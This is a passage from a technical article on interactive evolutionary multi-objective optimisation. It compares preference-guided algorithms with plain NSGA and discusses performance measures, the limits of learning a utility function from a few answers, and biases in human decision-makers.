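| PBO-R-NSGA-III | 48% better | 76% worse | 53% better | 109% worse |
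| DT-EMOA | 43% better | 131% worse | 43% better | 184% worse |

Plain NSGA spreads its population over the whole front, so some solution is usually fairly close to the most preferred one. A guided search gathers its population in a region of interest, so if that region misses the most preferred solution even slightly, the whole population misses it. In one run on DTLZ2 with five objectives and a Chebyshev decision-maker, PBO-R-NSGA-III ended with a tight cluster very far from the most preferred solution, while DT-PBO-NSGA had a much broader region that included that solution.

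All three guided algorithms fell further behind plain NSGA between four and five objectives. Plain NSGA might still lose this advantage as more objectives are added, because a fixed number of solutions covers a larger front more thinly. With five objectives, the population of 128 amounts to only three or four solutions along each dimension of the front. Any turning point, however, must lie beyond the range that Quadt and colleagues tested.

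With plain NSGA, somebody still has to find the good solution among the 96 in its population with four objectives, which is the obvious argument for the guided algorithms, as the first section noted. A decision-maker can find the best in 95 comparisons by comparing two solutions, keeping the winner, comparing it with the next one, and so on. At the 2.8 seconds per answer that Chen and colleagues measured, this takes about four and a half minutes. Their participants were comparing pictures, and two rows of four numbers would take longer, but even ten seconds per comparison adds up to only 16 minutes, which a team choosing a car body could easily spare.

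A guided algorithm's final population also has 96 solutions, and the figures for its best solution assume that the decision-maker picks the right one. But guided algorithms do protect against a poor choice, because most of their other solutions are good.

It would be fairer to allow the same number of answers in both cases. With four objectives, the guided algorithms ask 16 questions. A decision-maker who saves those answers until the end can find the best of 17 solutions drawn at random from plain NSGA's population. If k solutions are drawn from N, the best of them has an expected rank of

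(N + 1) / (k + 1)

in the whole population. For N = 96 and k = 17, this is 97/18, or about 5.4. The decision-maker would therefore end up, on average, with roughly the fifth-best of the 96 solutions. With five objectives and 20 answers, it would be about the sixth-best of 128. They could probably do better still by first comparing solutions from different parts of the front and then looking at the winner's neighbours.

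Quadt and colleagues did not include this baseline, so it is unclear whether a guided algorithm's recommendation after 16 answers is better than the fifth-best solution of an unguided search. If it isn't, the decision-maker could answer the same questions after the search and do just as well on these problems. They would lose only the chance to learn and change their mind during the search, which can't benefit a simulated decision-maker with a fixed utility function.

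### Average, best and returned solution

Each performance measure corresponds to a different way of making the final choice. The average utility of a population is what a decision-maker can expect from picking a solution at random. The best utility is what they get from a perfect choice. The 2022 and 2023 studies instead measured the utility of the solution the algorithm returned, which is what a decision-maker gets by accepting its recommendation.

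Real users will usually fall somewhere between a random choice and a perfect one. Suppose a cautious algorithm ends with four cars whose utilities are 0.95, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.35, where higher is better. A more aggressive one ends with 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.80. The decision-maker looks at some of the cars in random order and keeps the best one seen:

| Final comparisons | Expected utility, cautious algorithm | Expected utility, aggressive algorithm |
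|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The aggressive algorithm is better for someone who makes at most one comparison at the end, and the cautious one for someone who makes two or three. The two measures in the October 2026 comparison correspond to the top and bottom rows, and they give opposite but valid rankings of the algorithms.

Changing a parameter can also move an algorithm from one column towards the other. Quadt and colleagues tested DT-PBO-NSGA with error-free answers and a very high λ, so that more questions went into refining the best box. The average improved a lot and the best solution got slightly worse, which they regard as the better trade-off for decision-makers who never make mistakes. So some of the difference between algorithms may come from how their designers set such parameters.

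The utility of the returned solution seems the most useful single measure. It scores only the solution the algorithm recommends, so it penalises an algorithm that finds a good solution but rates a worse one higher. In the example, if the cautious algorithm recommends its second-best car, it scores 0.60, even though it also found a car with a utility of 0.95. But a low score doesn't show whether the search failed to produce a good solution or the preference model failed to recognise one.

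The 2022 study by Shavarani and colleagues includes a control, called golden mode, in which BCEMOA searches with the true utility function, without querying the decision-maker. Suppose the best attainable utility is 0.90, golden mode reaches 0.88, and the ordinary algorithm reaches 0.70. The search then accounts for a loss of 0.02, and having to learn the preferences accounts for the other 0.18. In the study, golden mode also optimised only the relevant objectives, so its advantage over plain BCEMOA comes from both knowing the utility function and leaving out irrelevant objectives. The same control for DT-EMOA would show how much of its poor performance comes from NSGA-II and how much from the tree.

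### Measuring effort and speed

All of these measures fix the number of questions. Yadav and Deb propose fixing the goal instead, then counting how many times the algorithm consults the decision-maker and how many solutions it evaluates to reach that goal. They also propose measuring the share of runs that succeed.

They also define a deviation from the target. Their simulated decision-maker gives each objective a class: 1 if it should improve as far as possible, 2 if it should improve to some level, 3 if it is satisfactory, and 4 if it may get worse. With M objectives, the deviation is

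(|3 − class₁| + |3 − class₂| + … + |3 − class_M|) / 2M

For a car that needs to be much lighter (class 1), is safe enough (3) and is more comfortable than necessary (4), this gives (2 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.5. Shortfalls in the same class count equally, whatever their sizes. Unnecessary comfort also counts as a deviation, even though a run succeeds if every objective falls in class 3 or 4.

Mathematical work on running times uses another measure. Neumann and Nguyen, in *On the Impact of Utility Functions in Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, analyse how long an algorithm takes to first produce a Pareto-optimal solution that the decision-maker likes best. This measure suits proofs, but it counts a run as successful even if the algorithm later discards that solution. Quadt and colleagues observed runs in which the best solution in the population got worse after a round of questions,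 because the new region of interest no longer contained the most preferred solution.

### What the percentages mean

The size of a figure such as "131% worse" for a best solution depends on where the utility scale starts. Quadt and colleagues minimise utility on a scale from 0 to about 1, and good solutions lie close to 0, so a small difference can be a large percentage. Suppose plain NSGA's best solution has a utility of 0.05 and a guided algorithm's has 0.088. The guided algorithm is then 76% worse. If each utility is subtracted from 1, so that higher is better, the values become 0.95 and 0.912, and the same algorithm is 4% worse.

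The percentages for averages have a different base. If plain NSGA's population averages 0.25, an improvement of 48% lowers the average by 0.12 to 0.13, while the best solution worsens by 0.038. These values are typical of the results with four objectives. The trade-off is far less one-sided in utility than in the percentages Quadt and colleagues compare. They argue that a further gain of 2 to 7 percentage points in the average comes with a loss of 69 to 124 points in the best solution.

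Ceyhan's measure from the tests of ParetoChat avoids this problem by expressing the shortfall as a percentage of the range of utility values on the Pareto front. If that range runs from 0.05 to 0.65, the guided algorithm's shortfall of 0.038 is about 6% of it, and reversing the scale does not change that percentage. Using percentages would also make results for different utility functions easier to compare, which ranks do not allow.

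Comparisons of average utility also depend on which utility function is used to represent the decision-maker's preferences. When outcomes are certain, any increasing transformation of a utility function describes the same preferences, as the first section explained. Suppose one population has two solutions with utilities of 0.5 each, and another has utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, where higher is better. The second has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.50. After taking square roots, the first has the higher average, 0.71 to 0.70. No increasing transformation can change which population contains the solution with the highest utility, which is a reason to give more weight to the results for best solutions, even though their percentages exaggerate the differences.

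### From test problems to real ones

The choice of test problems can reverse the order of the algorithms. The table shows the median utility of the best solution for some of the problems with four objectives, where lower is better:

| Problem | DT-PBO-NSGA | PBO-R-NSGA-III | DT-EMOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.092 |
| DTLZ7 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.157 |
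| WFG1 | 0.086 | 0.153 | 0.132 |
| WFG4 | 0.046 | 0.126 | 0.070 |
| WFG9 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.085 |

On these DTLZ problems, PBO-R-NSGA-III is about as good as DT-PBO-NSGA, and DT-EMOA is clearly behind. On the WFG problems, PBO-R-NSGA-III comes last. The pattern is similar across the full set of problems with four objectives, where PBO-R-NSGA-III has a better mean rank than DT-EMOA on all seven DTLZ problems and a worse one on seven of the nine WFG problems. From the DTLZ results alone, one would have concluded that the Gaussian process was much better than the tree in DT-EMOA.

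DT-PBO-NSGA does worse than PBO-R-NSGA-III on DTLZ6. With more than two objectives, the front of this problem is little more than a curve, which boxes with straight sides fit badly. PBO-R-NSGA-III's best solution had a mean rank of 1.1 to 1.3 there, compared with 2.1 to 2.2 for DT-PBO-NSGA's. It is hard to know before the search whether a real front looks more like DTLZ6 or WFG4.

The test problems have some artificial features that affect what we can learn from a test. Shavarani and colleagues point out that on the DTLZ problems, optimising some of the objectives also optimises the rest. Without an adjustment, the front can collapse to a single point when the search considers only a few objectives. In their 2022 study, they therefore restricted the range of the design variables on DTLZ1 and DTLZ2, and waited until they had inspected the fronts to choose which two objectives the decision-maker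 would care about. Car design differs from these problems, because making a car lighter does not automatically make it safer.

The car crash problem described in the first section is the closest Quadt and colleagues come to a real application. It usefully demonstrates how to read the learned tree, but they ran only their own algorithm on it, with a Chebyshev decision-maker. The comparison therefore does not test any real engineering problem with an S-shaped utility function.

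The doubt also applies to evolutionary multiobjective algorithms in general. Zatarain Salazar, Hadka and colleagues (2024) write in *Diagnostic benchmarking of many-objective evolutionary algorithms for real-world problems* that, despite progress in research, it remains unclear how well these algorithms work in real-world scenarios.

Computing time is probably the biggest practical difference between the benchmarks and real problems. On WFG4 with four objectives, a run evaluates 96 new designs in each of 1,100 generations (700 before the first question and 400 after), or about 106,000 designs in total. This is quick when the objectives are formulas, but if each design needed an hour-long crash simulation, a single machine would take 12 years. A team with such a simulation might be able to evaluate only a few hundred designs, too few for plain NSGA to cover the front well. Plain NSGA's lead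 over the guided algorithms depends on that coverage, so guidance from the decision-maker might then help much more than it does on the benchmarks.

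## Why a few answers do not pin down a realistic utility function

The two interactive algorithms that Shavarani and colleagues tested in 2021 sometimes missed the most preferred solution. An interactive algorithm can miss it for several reasons. The decision-maker may have given too few answers, or the preference model may have the wrong shape. Answers may be close to random where utility is nearly flat. The search may have narrowed too early, or the questions may have covered only solutions it had already found. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers have tested only some of them separately.

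### What twelve answers can distinguish

Twelve yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹² = 4,096 cases. The Pareto front of a problem with three objectives is a surface, and 4,096 cells cover it in a 64-by-64 grid. If the front spans scores from 0 to 1 in both directions, each cell is about 0.016 wide. The table repeats the calculation for the other numbers of questions that Quadt and colleagues used.

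| Objectives | Answers | Cases | Steps along each dimension of the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 12 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 32 |

Even 32 steps per dimension would locate the best solution quite precisely, so the number of answers alone does not explain why algorithms miss it.

These figures are upper limits, and an algorithm can approach them only by assuming something about the utility function. Suppose there are two objectives, and utility rises to a single peak along the front and then falls. If the decision-maker prefers the solution a third of the way along to the one two thirds of the way along, the peak cannot be in the last third. Eight questions of this kind narrow the search to (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, of the front. Comparing two close neighbours in the middle would halve the range each time, but neighbours have almost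 the same utility, so the decision-maker would often choose the wrong one.

An S-shaped utility function may not have a single peak. The decision-maker in the reversal example preferred both extremes to the middle, and in such a case the rule could discard the third that contains the best solution. With no assumptions, 12 answers are enough to find the best of at most 13 solutions, because every other solution has to lose at least one comparison.

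Learning the whole utility function takes far more answers than finding its peak. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) applies a counting argument to rankings. Seven solutions have 5,040 possible rankings, but 12 pairwise comparisons can distinguish at most 4,096, so 12 answers cannot always determine the ranking. Ranking 64 solutions needs at least 296 answers. Stewart's function for three objectives has 12 curve parameters and two free weights, and 12 answers are too few to determine even which half of its range each of these 14 numbers lies in.

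Assumptions can also reduce the number of answers needed here. Jamieson and Nowak assume that each solution has a known position in d-dimensional space and that the decision-maker prefers solutions closer to some ideal point. For 64 solutions in two dimensions, their formula gives about two million possible rankings, which lowers the minimum from 296 answers to 21. Their algorithm goes through the pairs in turn and asks about a pair only when earlier answers don't already determine which solution is preferred. For n solutions, the average number of questions grows in proportion to d × log n.

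Choosing questions at random loses most of this advantage. In the same example, an algorithm that picks pairs at random must ask more than 1,400 of the 2,016 possible questions to have a 50% chance of determining the ranking. Yet of the 21 algorithms in a table by Quadt and colleagues, eight choose their questions at random and only three use active learning, which chooses questions based on the model's remaining uncertainty.

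### A model of the wrong shape

If no function in the model's family fits the decision-maker, more answers can make the model more certain without making it right. For example, a decision-maker might compare cars A, B and C on lightness and safety alone, and always prefer B to both of the others. An algorithm fits a weighted sum with weight w on lightness, using the probit model to allow for errors. B's utility minus A's is 0.3 − 0.7w, and B's utility minus C's is 0.7w − 0.4. These differences always add up to −0.1, so at least one is negative whatever the weight, and changing w to raise one lowers the other.

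If there are equally many answers of each kind, the best fit is w = 0.5, which puts B 0.05 behind both A and C. After a thousand answers, the estimate of w would have almost no uncertainty, but the algorithm would still rank B, the decision-maker's favourite car, last and count every answer as a mistake.

The cleanest experimental evidence comes from Branke and colleagues' test of NEMO on a non-convex front, where weighted sums led the search to the wrong end of the front and general additive functions led it to the right area. Only the family of functions changed, so the shape of the functions must have caused the difference. However, the hidden utility function was a Chebyshev function, not an S-curve.

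For S-curves, the evidence is less direct. Quadt and colleagues attribute DT-EMOA's poor results for type 3 decision-makers to its reliance on differences in scores. This explanation fits the reversal example, but the rival algorithms also differed from DT-EMOA in how they searched and chose questions. A direct test would train DT-EMOA's tree on the scores themselves and leave the rest unchanged.

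The usual remedy is a more flexible model, which needs more answers because each one reveals less about distant parts of the front.

Another remedy is to use the answers to choose the model, as BCEMOA does when it tests each candidate kernel on held-out answers. This test is weak with 12 answers. Random guessing would predict at least nine of the 12 correctly about 7% of the time, so the test can select an unsuitable kernel by chance, especially when there are many candidates.

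### Where utility is nearly flat

Under the probit model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap in utility between the two solutions and on the noise σ. For a gap of 0.02 and σ = 0.1, it is

Φ(0.02 / (√2 × 0.1)) = Φ(0.141) ≈ 0.56

The decision-maker would have to answer the same question about 210 times, with independent errors, before the majority answer had a 95% chance of being right. The table shows how quickly this improves as the gap grows. Its last column gives the information in bits, where one bit is the information from an error-free answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

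| Gap in utility | Correct answers | Repeats for 95% confidence | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 56% | about 210 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 64% | about 33 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 76% | 9 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 92% | 3 | 0.60 |

Twelve answers at a utility gap of 0.02 provide about 0.1 bits in total, whereas distinguishing the 4,096 cases takes 12 bits. An S-curve makes such small gaps common. If a type 3 decision-maker weights two objectives equally and has the example parameters from the section on realistic utility, cars that score (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3) differ in utility by only 0.005. With σ = 0.1, the decision-maker picks the better car 51% of the time.

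How much this matters depends on where the flat stretch lies. Near the top of the utility function, a wrong answer does little harm, since a solution with utility 0.02 below the best is nearly as good. An algorithm may end up far from the most preferred solution on the front and still return one the decision-maker likes almost as much. A flat stretch among poor solutions is worse because the answers there don't show which way the search should go.

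In the main comparison by Quadt and colleagues, the simulated decision-makers answered without error, so flat utility cannot have made their answers random. A correct answer can still mislead a model, because it shows which solution is better but not by how much. BCEMOA, for example, is designed to separate every compared pair by the same margin, whether the true gap is 0.005 or 0.5.

Quadt and colleagues averaged the results of their separate tests with noise over all types of utility function, so those results don't show whether noise did more damage for types 3 and 4, which have the longest flat stretches. The claim that flat utility makes algorithms fail with human decision-makers is an inference from the probit formula, and its strength depends on how noisy people's answers are.

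Repeating a question is a poor way to correct errors because people remember their earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm has a version for errors that persist under repetition, which finds a ranking that is probably close to correct, but the number of comparisons grows with d × (log n)² instead of d × log n. An algorithm can also compare solutions that are further apart, which makes the answers more reliable but locates the best solution less precisely. Or it can accept "about the same" as an answer, as the method of Dewancker and colleagues does. This shows where the utility function is flat without repeated questions, but gives no direction for the search.

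### Narrowing the search too early

In the October 2026 comparison, the best solution from each of the three guided algorithms was worse than plain NSGA's, possibly because their regions of interest narrowly missed the most preferred solution.

Quadt and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring the diagonal of the smallest box that contains the final population. As the number of objectives grew, DT-PBO-NSGA's box became increasingly larger than those of the other two algorithms, and its best solution was usually better than theirs. However, the three algorithms differ in many other ways, so this pattern could have another cause.

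A stronger test changes only λ, which sets how much DT-PBO-NSGA refines its best box; a higher value shrinks the region of interest. With error-free answers, raising λ from 1.5 to a very high value improved the population's average utility by 0.21 but worsened its best utility by 0.03. With noise of σ = 0.1 in the answers, the same change left the average unchanged and worsened the best utility by 0.15. Narrowing therefore causes an algorithm to lose good solutions, and the loss is much larger when the answers are unreliable.

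The risk also compounds over several rounds of narrowing. Suppose each round keeps the most preferred solution inside the region with probability 0.9, and the search never returns to an area it has left. After four rounds, the solution has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of still being inside. To raise that chance to 95%, each round would need to keep the solution with a probability of almost 99%.

Real algorithms can sometimes return to a region they have left. If a later answer makes a different box the best, DT-PBO-NSGA merges its archive into the population. This requires no extra simulations, because the archive contains only designs the search has already evaluated. But the archive helps the search recover only if a later answer reveals the mistake, and with four and five objectives, DT-PBO-NSGA's best solution was still worse than plain NSGA's.

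Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because Quadt and colleagues measured only the best solution in the final population, even if the archive held a better one. Showing the decision-maker both the final population and the archive would be easy, but with four objectives it would increase the number of solutions to look through from 96 to as many as 288. Another remedy is to narrow more slowly, but that also requires more comparisons at the end.

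### Asking only about solutions already found

In most interactive algorithms, the decision-maker judges solutions from the current population. DT-PBO-NSGA chooses which boxes to compare and then picks solutions at random from those in its population and archive. If the search has not yet found a solution in some part of the front, the decision-maker cannot express a preference for that part.

In the car crash problem, asking only about solutions near the front also led the learned tree to favour heavier cars. Asking the decision-maker to compare two imaginary cars with equal deceleration and intrusion but different weights would have tested directly whether they wanted a heavier car.

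*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) lets the decision-maker compare such hypothetical outcomes. The method is meant for slow experiments, such as online tests that show different versions of a product to different users. One Gaussian process predicts the outcomes of a design, and another learns the decision-maker's utility for those outcomes. The decision-maker can answer a series of questions without waiting for an experiment between them.

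It is hard to decide which imaginary outcomes to include. Too small a range can leave out the best attainable solution, while with too large a range the decision-maker wastes answers on outcomes that no design can produce. Suppose lightness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1, and the attainable cars are those whose two scores add up to between 0.9 and 1.1. These cars fill only 19% of the square of possible scores. If a question compares two points picked at random from the whole square, the chance that both are attainable is less than 4%.

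Lin and colleagues therefore use the experiments to guide the questions:

1. Fit the first Gaussian process to the results of the experiments so far.
2. Draw at random one function that is plausible given those results. It implies a set of attainable outcomes.
3. From that set, choose the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility, which is the qEUBO rule for two options.
4. Ask the decision-maker to compare the pair, update the utility model, and draw a new function for the next question.

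As more results come in, the plausible functions become more alike, and more of the questions are about outcomes that designs can achieve. At the end, the decision-maker sees the results of all the experiments and picks one of the tested designs.

On simulated problems that included vehicle design, this approach did significantly better than mapping the whole front or using methods that compare only tested designs. The most successful ways of choosing questions used the predictions of attainable outcomes. But the competing methods also modelled preferences differently, for example by learning utility directly from the design variables, so the results support the approach as a whole but do not show how much of the gain came from asking about hypothetical outcomes. The approach also depends on good predictions, and people may find it harder to judge a car that exists only as a set of numbers.

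### When perfect answers are not enough

Mathematical work on running times avoids the problem of learning from few answers by studying algorithms that can consult an error-free decision-maker without limit. The simplest, called (1+1) iEA, holds one solution, written as an n-bit string. In each step it copies the string and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n. It keeps the copy if it is at least as good as the original on every objective, and discards it if the original dominates. If each is better on some objective, the decision-maker chooses between them according to a fixed utility function. The running time is the number of solutions the algorithm evaluates before it first produces a most preferred Pareto-optimal one.

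In *Towards Running Time Analysis of Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Lu, Bian and Qian trace this work to a 2012 analysis of two simple two-objective problems. That analysis proved that performance can get far worse when the utility function is non-linear.

Neumann and Nguyen then showed when a weighted sum makes the problem easy. Suppose every objective is linear, meaning that each bit set to 1 adds a fixed amount to it. If bit i adds wᵢⱼ to objective j, and the decision-maker gives objective j the weight λⱼ, then the weighted sum is

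g(x) = Σᵢ (Σⱼ λⱼwᵢⱼ) xᵢ

This is again a linear function of the bits. The interactive algorithm accepts the same changes as an ordinary algorithm that optimises g. Any upper bound on the running time for the single-objective problem therefore also holds with several objectives, provided both algorithms start from a solution that meets the constraints. For example, when the algorithm packs items to maximise profit and minimise weight, with no limit on either, its expected running time is at most proportional to n log n.

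With a Chebyshev function, the same packing problem can take exponentially long. Suppose there are ten items. The large one has a profit of 10 and a weight of 9, and each of the nine small ones has a profit of 1 and a weight of 1. The decision-maker wants to minimise

½ × the larger of (20 − profit) and (weight + 2)

| Items packed | Profit | Weight | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large item only | 10 | 9 | 5.5 |
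| All nine small items | 9 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Eight small items | 8 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Large item and one small item | 11 | 10 | 6.0 |

If the search reaches the nine small items, the decision-maker rejects every change except the one that swaps them all for the large item. That swap requires flipping all ten bits at once, which has a probability of one in ten billion per step. Neumann and Nguyen prove that, for the general version with n items, the running time is exponential in n with a probability that stays above some fixed positive value as n grows.

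The nine small items have the same value as the optimum, 5.5, so the decision-maker loses nothing under this utility function. The run counts as a failure only because the large item alone offers more profit for the same weight, so it dominates them. The theorem shows that the search can get stuck at a dominated solution, but not that this solution has low utility.

A weighted sum does not guarantee success either when the objectives are not linear. In another problem that Neumann and Nguyen analyse, each objective counts how many bits match a target string before the first mismatch. The two targets agree on the first half of the bits and differ on the rest. By chance, the search may match several bits in the second half of the less preferred target. It can then switch to the preferred target only by changing several particular bits in a single step, because the decision-maker rejects any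 smaller change as a loss. With 100 bits, a weight of 0.6 on the preferred target and ten such bits matched, the theorem gives a running time of at least 4.6 million evaluations. It guarantees this for only about one run in 1,100, so such long runs may be rare.

Lu and colleagues extend the analysis from a single solution to a population. Their algorithm, R-NSGA-II, replaces the crowding distance in NSGA-II with distance to a reference point, which they place exactly at the decision-maker's preferred point on the front. On a problem whose two objectives are the number of zeros and the number of ones in a string of length n, both algorithms have a running time of at most order N × n log n, where N is the population size. This bound holds for R-NSGA-II with any population size, but for NSGA-II only when N is at least 4(n + 1). With a small fixed population, R-NSGA-II therefore has an upper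 bound that is lower by a factor of about n. The reference point also helped on a second problem, in which the search has to cross a gap to reach the end of the front.

A small change to the first problem reverses the result. Lu and colleagues make the string of all zeros the preferred solution and give it the scores (−n, 2n). Every other string keeps its old scores, so strings with more ones score closer to the target even though they share fewer bits with it. The scores lead R-NSGA-II towards the string of all ones, and its expected running time grows at least as fast as n^(n/4), which is about 10¹⁶ for 40 bits. Plain NSGA-II, with a large enough population, spreads along the front and reaches the preferred string in time on the order of N × n log n.

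This failure can also occur with a linear utility function. A weighted sum with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 also ranks the string of all zeros first and, among the other strings, prefers those with more ones. For ten bits, it gives 8 to the string of all zeros, 6 to the string of all ones, and 5 to a string with five zeros and five ones. Truthful answers from a decision-maker with this utility function would therefore lead the search in the wrong direction.

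Lu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with 1,000 runs per problem size. On the altered problem, R-NSGA-II almost always reached its limit of 100,000 evaluations. It was also much slower than NSGA-II on NK-landscapes, artificial problems in which the effect of each bit depends on several others. The researchers expect the same on real problems where small design changes can have large, irregular effects, and they recommend keeping some diversity in the population instead of relying on the decision-maker alone.

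The theorems show that a search can fail even when the other causes of failure are absent. In the altered problem, the preferred point is known exactly from the start, and the search fails because it steers towards that point. Spreading the population over the whole front would help there, but asking the decision-maker more questions would not. The theorems do not cover S-shaped utility functions or preference models learned from a dozen answers.

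## Answers that do not come from one fixed utility function

The algorithms described so far assume that each answer measures, perhaps with noise, a fixed utility function, but real answers do not always fit this assumption. In *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990) watched 72 management students in Helsinki choose a washing machine. One student first picked a machine that cost $473 and took 65 minutes per wash, although the list included one that cost $395 and took 76 minutes. In the next round, the student saw both machines again and picked the cheaper one.

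This could be a slip, which an algorithm should average out. But the student might also have changed their mind, cared about something that was not in the table, or reacted to the order in which the machines were shown. An algorithm given only the two answers can't distinguish these explanations.

### Questions that influence the answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or option one sees. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, measured it with 320 people who imagined renting a flat for between 700 and 1,500 euros a month. Each participant had to find the midpoint in value, the rent at which a drop from 1,500 euros to that rent is worth as much as a further drop to 700. One group first considered 860 and 1,020 euros as possible midpoints, and another first considered 1,340 and 1,180.

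On a scale from 0 for the lowest rent to 1 for the highest, the first group's midpoint averaged 0.42 and the second group's 0.49, a difference of 56 euros. For commuting distance, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45. The procedure's consistency check only compares a person's points with one another, so it does not detect a suggestion that shifts them all in the same direction.

Sun and colleagues also tried making no suggestion, or making one low and one high suggestion. The midpoints for rent were then 0.43 to 0.46, between those of the two anchored groups. The midpoints for distance were 0.39 to 0.41, about the same as after a low suggestion. The three remedies did not differ significantly, so it makes sense to choose the easiest, which is to suggest nothing.

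In an interactive method, the first solution shown can act as an anchor. *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997) tested this on a production problem with three objectives. The starting point affected people's final solutions when they used Zionts and Wallenius's method, which learns weights from yes-or-no questions, but had no significant effect when they used a method that let them search freely. Buchanan and Corner suggest that the structure of the method explains the difference.

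Questions about gambles have a problem of their own. In the standard gamble, the decision-maker compares car C for certain with a gamble between the best car, B, and the worst, A. Suppose C's utility is 0.5, halfway between A's 0 and B's 1. Someone offered C for certain may start to think of it as already theirs. The gamble then offers a gain of 0.5 with probability p and a loss of 0.5 otherwise. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, they are indifferent when

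p × 0.5 = (1 − p) × 2.25 × 0.5

which gives p = 0.69, so the analyst records a utility of 0.69 instead of 0.5. An analyst who fixes the probability and varies the certain outcome may get a different figure. In 1985, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker found such a mismatch in choices about money: for gains, people seemed more averse to risk when they adjusted the probability than when they adjusted the certain amount.

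Even the way a person ranks two gambles can depend on how the question is asked. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared gambles such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 33% chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the first but demanded a higher price to sell the second. People seem to focus more on the amount of money when setting a price and more on the odds when choosing.

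### Choices that go round in circles

The students in Helsinki searched freely. They named target values, the program showed a series of undominated options leading towards those targets, and they picked the one they liked best. They could then change the targets and continue from there. The students first chose among 33 washing machines, stopping after an average of 1.9 rounds, and then among 43 homes, stopping after an average of 2.3.

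Although the students made so few choices, 32% contradicted themselves at least once over the washing machines and 18% over the homes. Two of the researchers suspected that these students had not taken the task seriously, so they tried the program themselves and also gave contradictory answers. Korhonen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the students may simply have been indifferent between two options.

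Their explanation is that people compare each option with the one they currently hold. They show how this can lead to a cycle with options like P = (0, 1.5), Q = (1.1, 0.5) and R = (0.6, 1.0), where the numbers are scores on two criteria. A change on the first criterion counts at its full size, a change on the second counts as the square root of its size, and losses count 1.075 times as much as gains.

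| Move | First criterion | Second criterion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | +1.10 | −1.08 | +0.03 |
| Q to R | −0.54 | +0.71 | +0.17 |
| R to P | −0.65 | +0.71 | +0.06 |

Each move feels like an improvement to the decision-maker, but the third leads back to the start. This happens because the square root gives a single one-point loss on the second criterion less weight than two separate half-point gains. No fixed utility function can produce this pattern, since it would have to rank Q above P, R above Q and P above R.

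If losses count more than 1.5 times as much as gains, the person stays with whichever of the three solutions they start with. Korhonen and colleagues think this loss aversion explains why people finish so quickly with many interactive methods. If so, a quick finish is poor evidence that someone has found their favourite solution.

### Objectives the algorithm does not know about

Suppose the decision-maker prefers car E to car B because E is cheaper, but price is not among the objectives. The preference then looks irrational, since B is lighter, more comfortable and just as safe. Shavarani and colleagues (2022) call an objective *hidden* if the decision-maker cares about it but the algorithm does not optimise it, and *irrelevant* if it has no effect on the decision-maker's utility. They give the example of a program that plans school lunches and combines the repetition of different food groups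 into one variety score. Someone might reject a menu because it repeats one kind of food too often, without being able to say why.

Their method looks for both kinds of objective in the rankings that BCEMOA already collects:

1. Show the decision-maker five solutions with their values on every candidate objective, including those the search is ignoring, and ask for a ranking.
2. For each objective, calculate the correlation r between its values and the ranks of all n solutions ranked so far.
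3. Convert r into the statistic F = (n − 2) × r² / (1 − r²), and F into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the objective were unrelated to the ranking.
4. Keep either a fixed number of objectives with the lowest p-values, or every objective with a p-value below a threshold τ, but always at least two.
5. Continue the search with these objectives only.

For example, a decision-maker who cares only about safety would rank the five original cars C first, B and E joint second, D fourth and A last. The method then gets these results:

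| Objective | Correlation with rank | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.95 | 30.7 | 0.01 |
| Lightness | 0.75 | 3.9 | 0.14 |
| Comfort | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the method drops comfort but keeps lightness, which is just as irrelevant. The lighter cars in this set are less safe, so lightness also predicts the ranking. The sign of the correlation would reveal the mistake, because lighter cars rank worse, but squaring r removes the sign. A second version fits one model to all objectives and repeatedly removes the least useful one. This accounts for correlations between objectives, but it brought no overall gain in the experiments.

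Dropping irrelevant objectives worked well on the DTLZ problems. To test the search for hidden objectives, Shavarani and colleagues kept the number of optimised objectives fixed, so that adding one meant removing another. On DTLZ1 with ten objectives, the search significantly improved the final solution for three of the four utility functions, but with four or 20 objectives it made almost no difference. On NK-landscapes, neither version of the test improved utility significantly.

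The reduction in computing was more consistent. When the search could drop objectives, it calculated up to 80% fewer objective values. In one example with 20 objectives, plain BCEMOA spent 10% of these calculations on the two objectives that mattered, while the new method spent 67%. With crash simulations, this reduction could matter more than a small gain in utility.

The method can also drop an objective because the search has already optimised it. If all five cars shown have a safety score of 0.9, safety no longer correlates with the decision-maker's ranking. In tests with ten objectives, the method usually found the two relevant ones after the first ranking, but by the sixth it had often brought back most of the other eight.

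More basically, the method can detect a hidden objective only if it is on the list of candidates. It could detect that price matters if the table includes prices, but not that the decision-maker dislikes the car's shape.

### Preferences that change during the search

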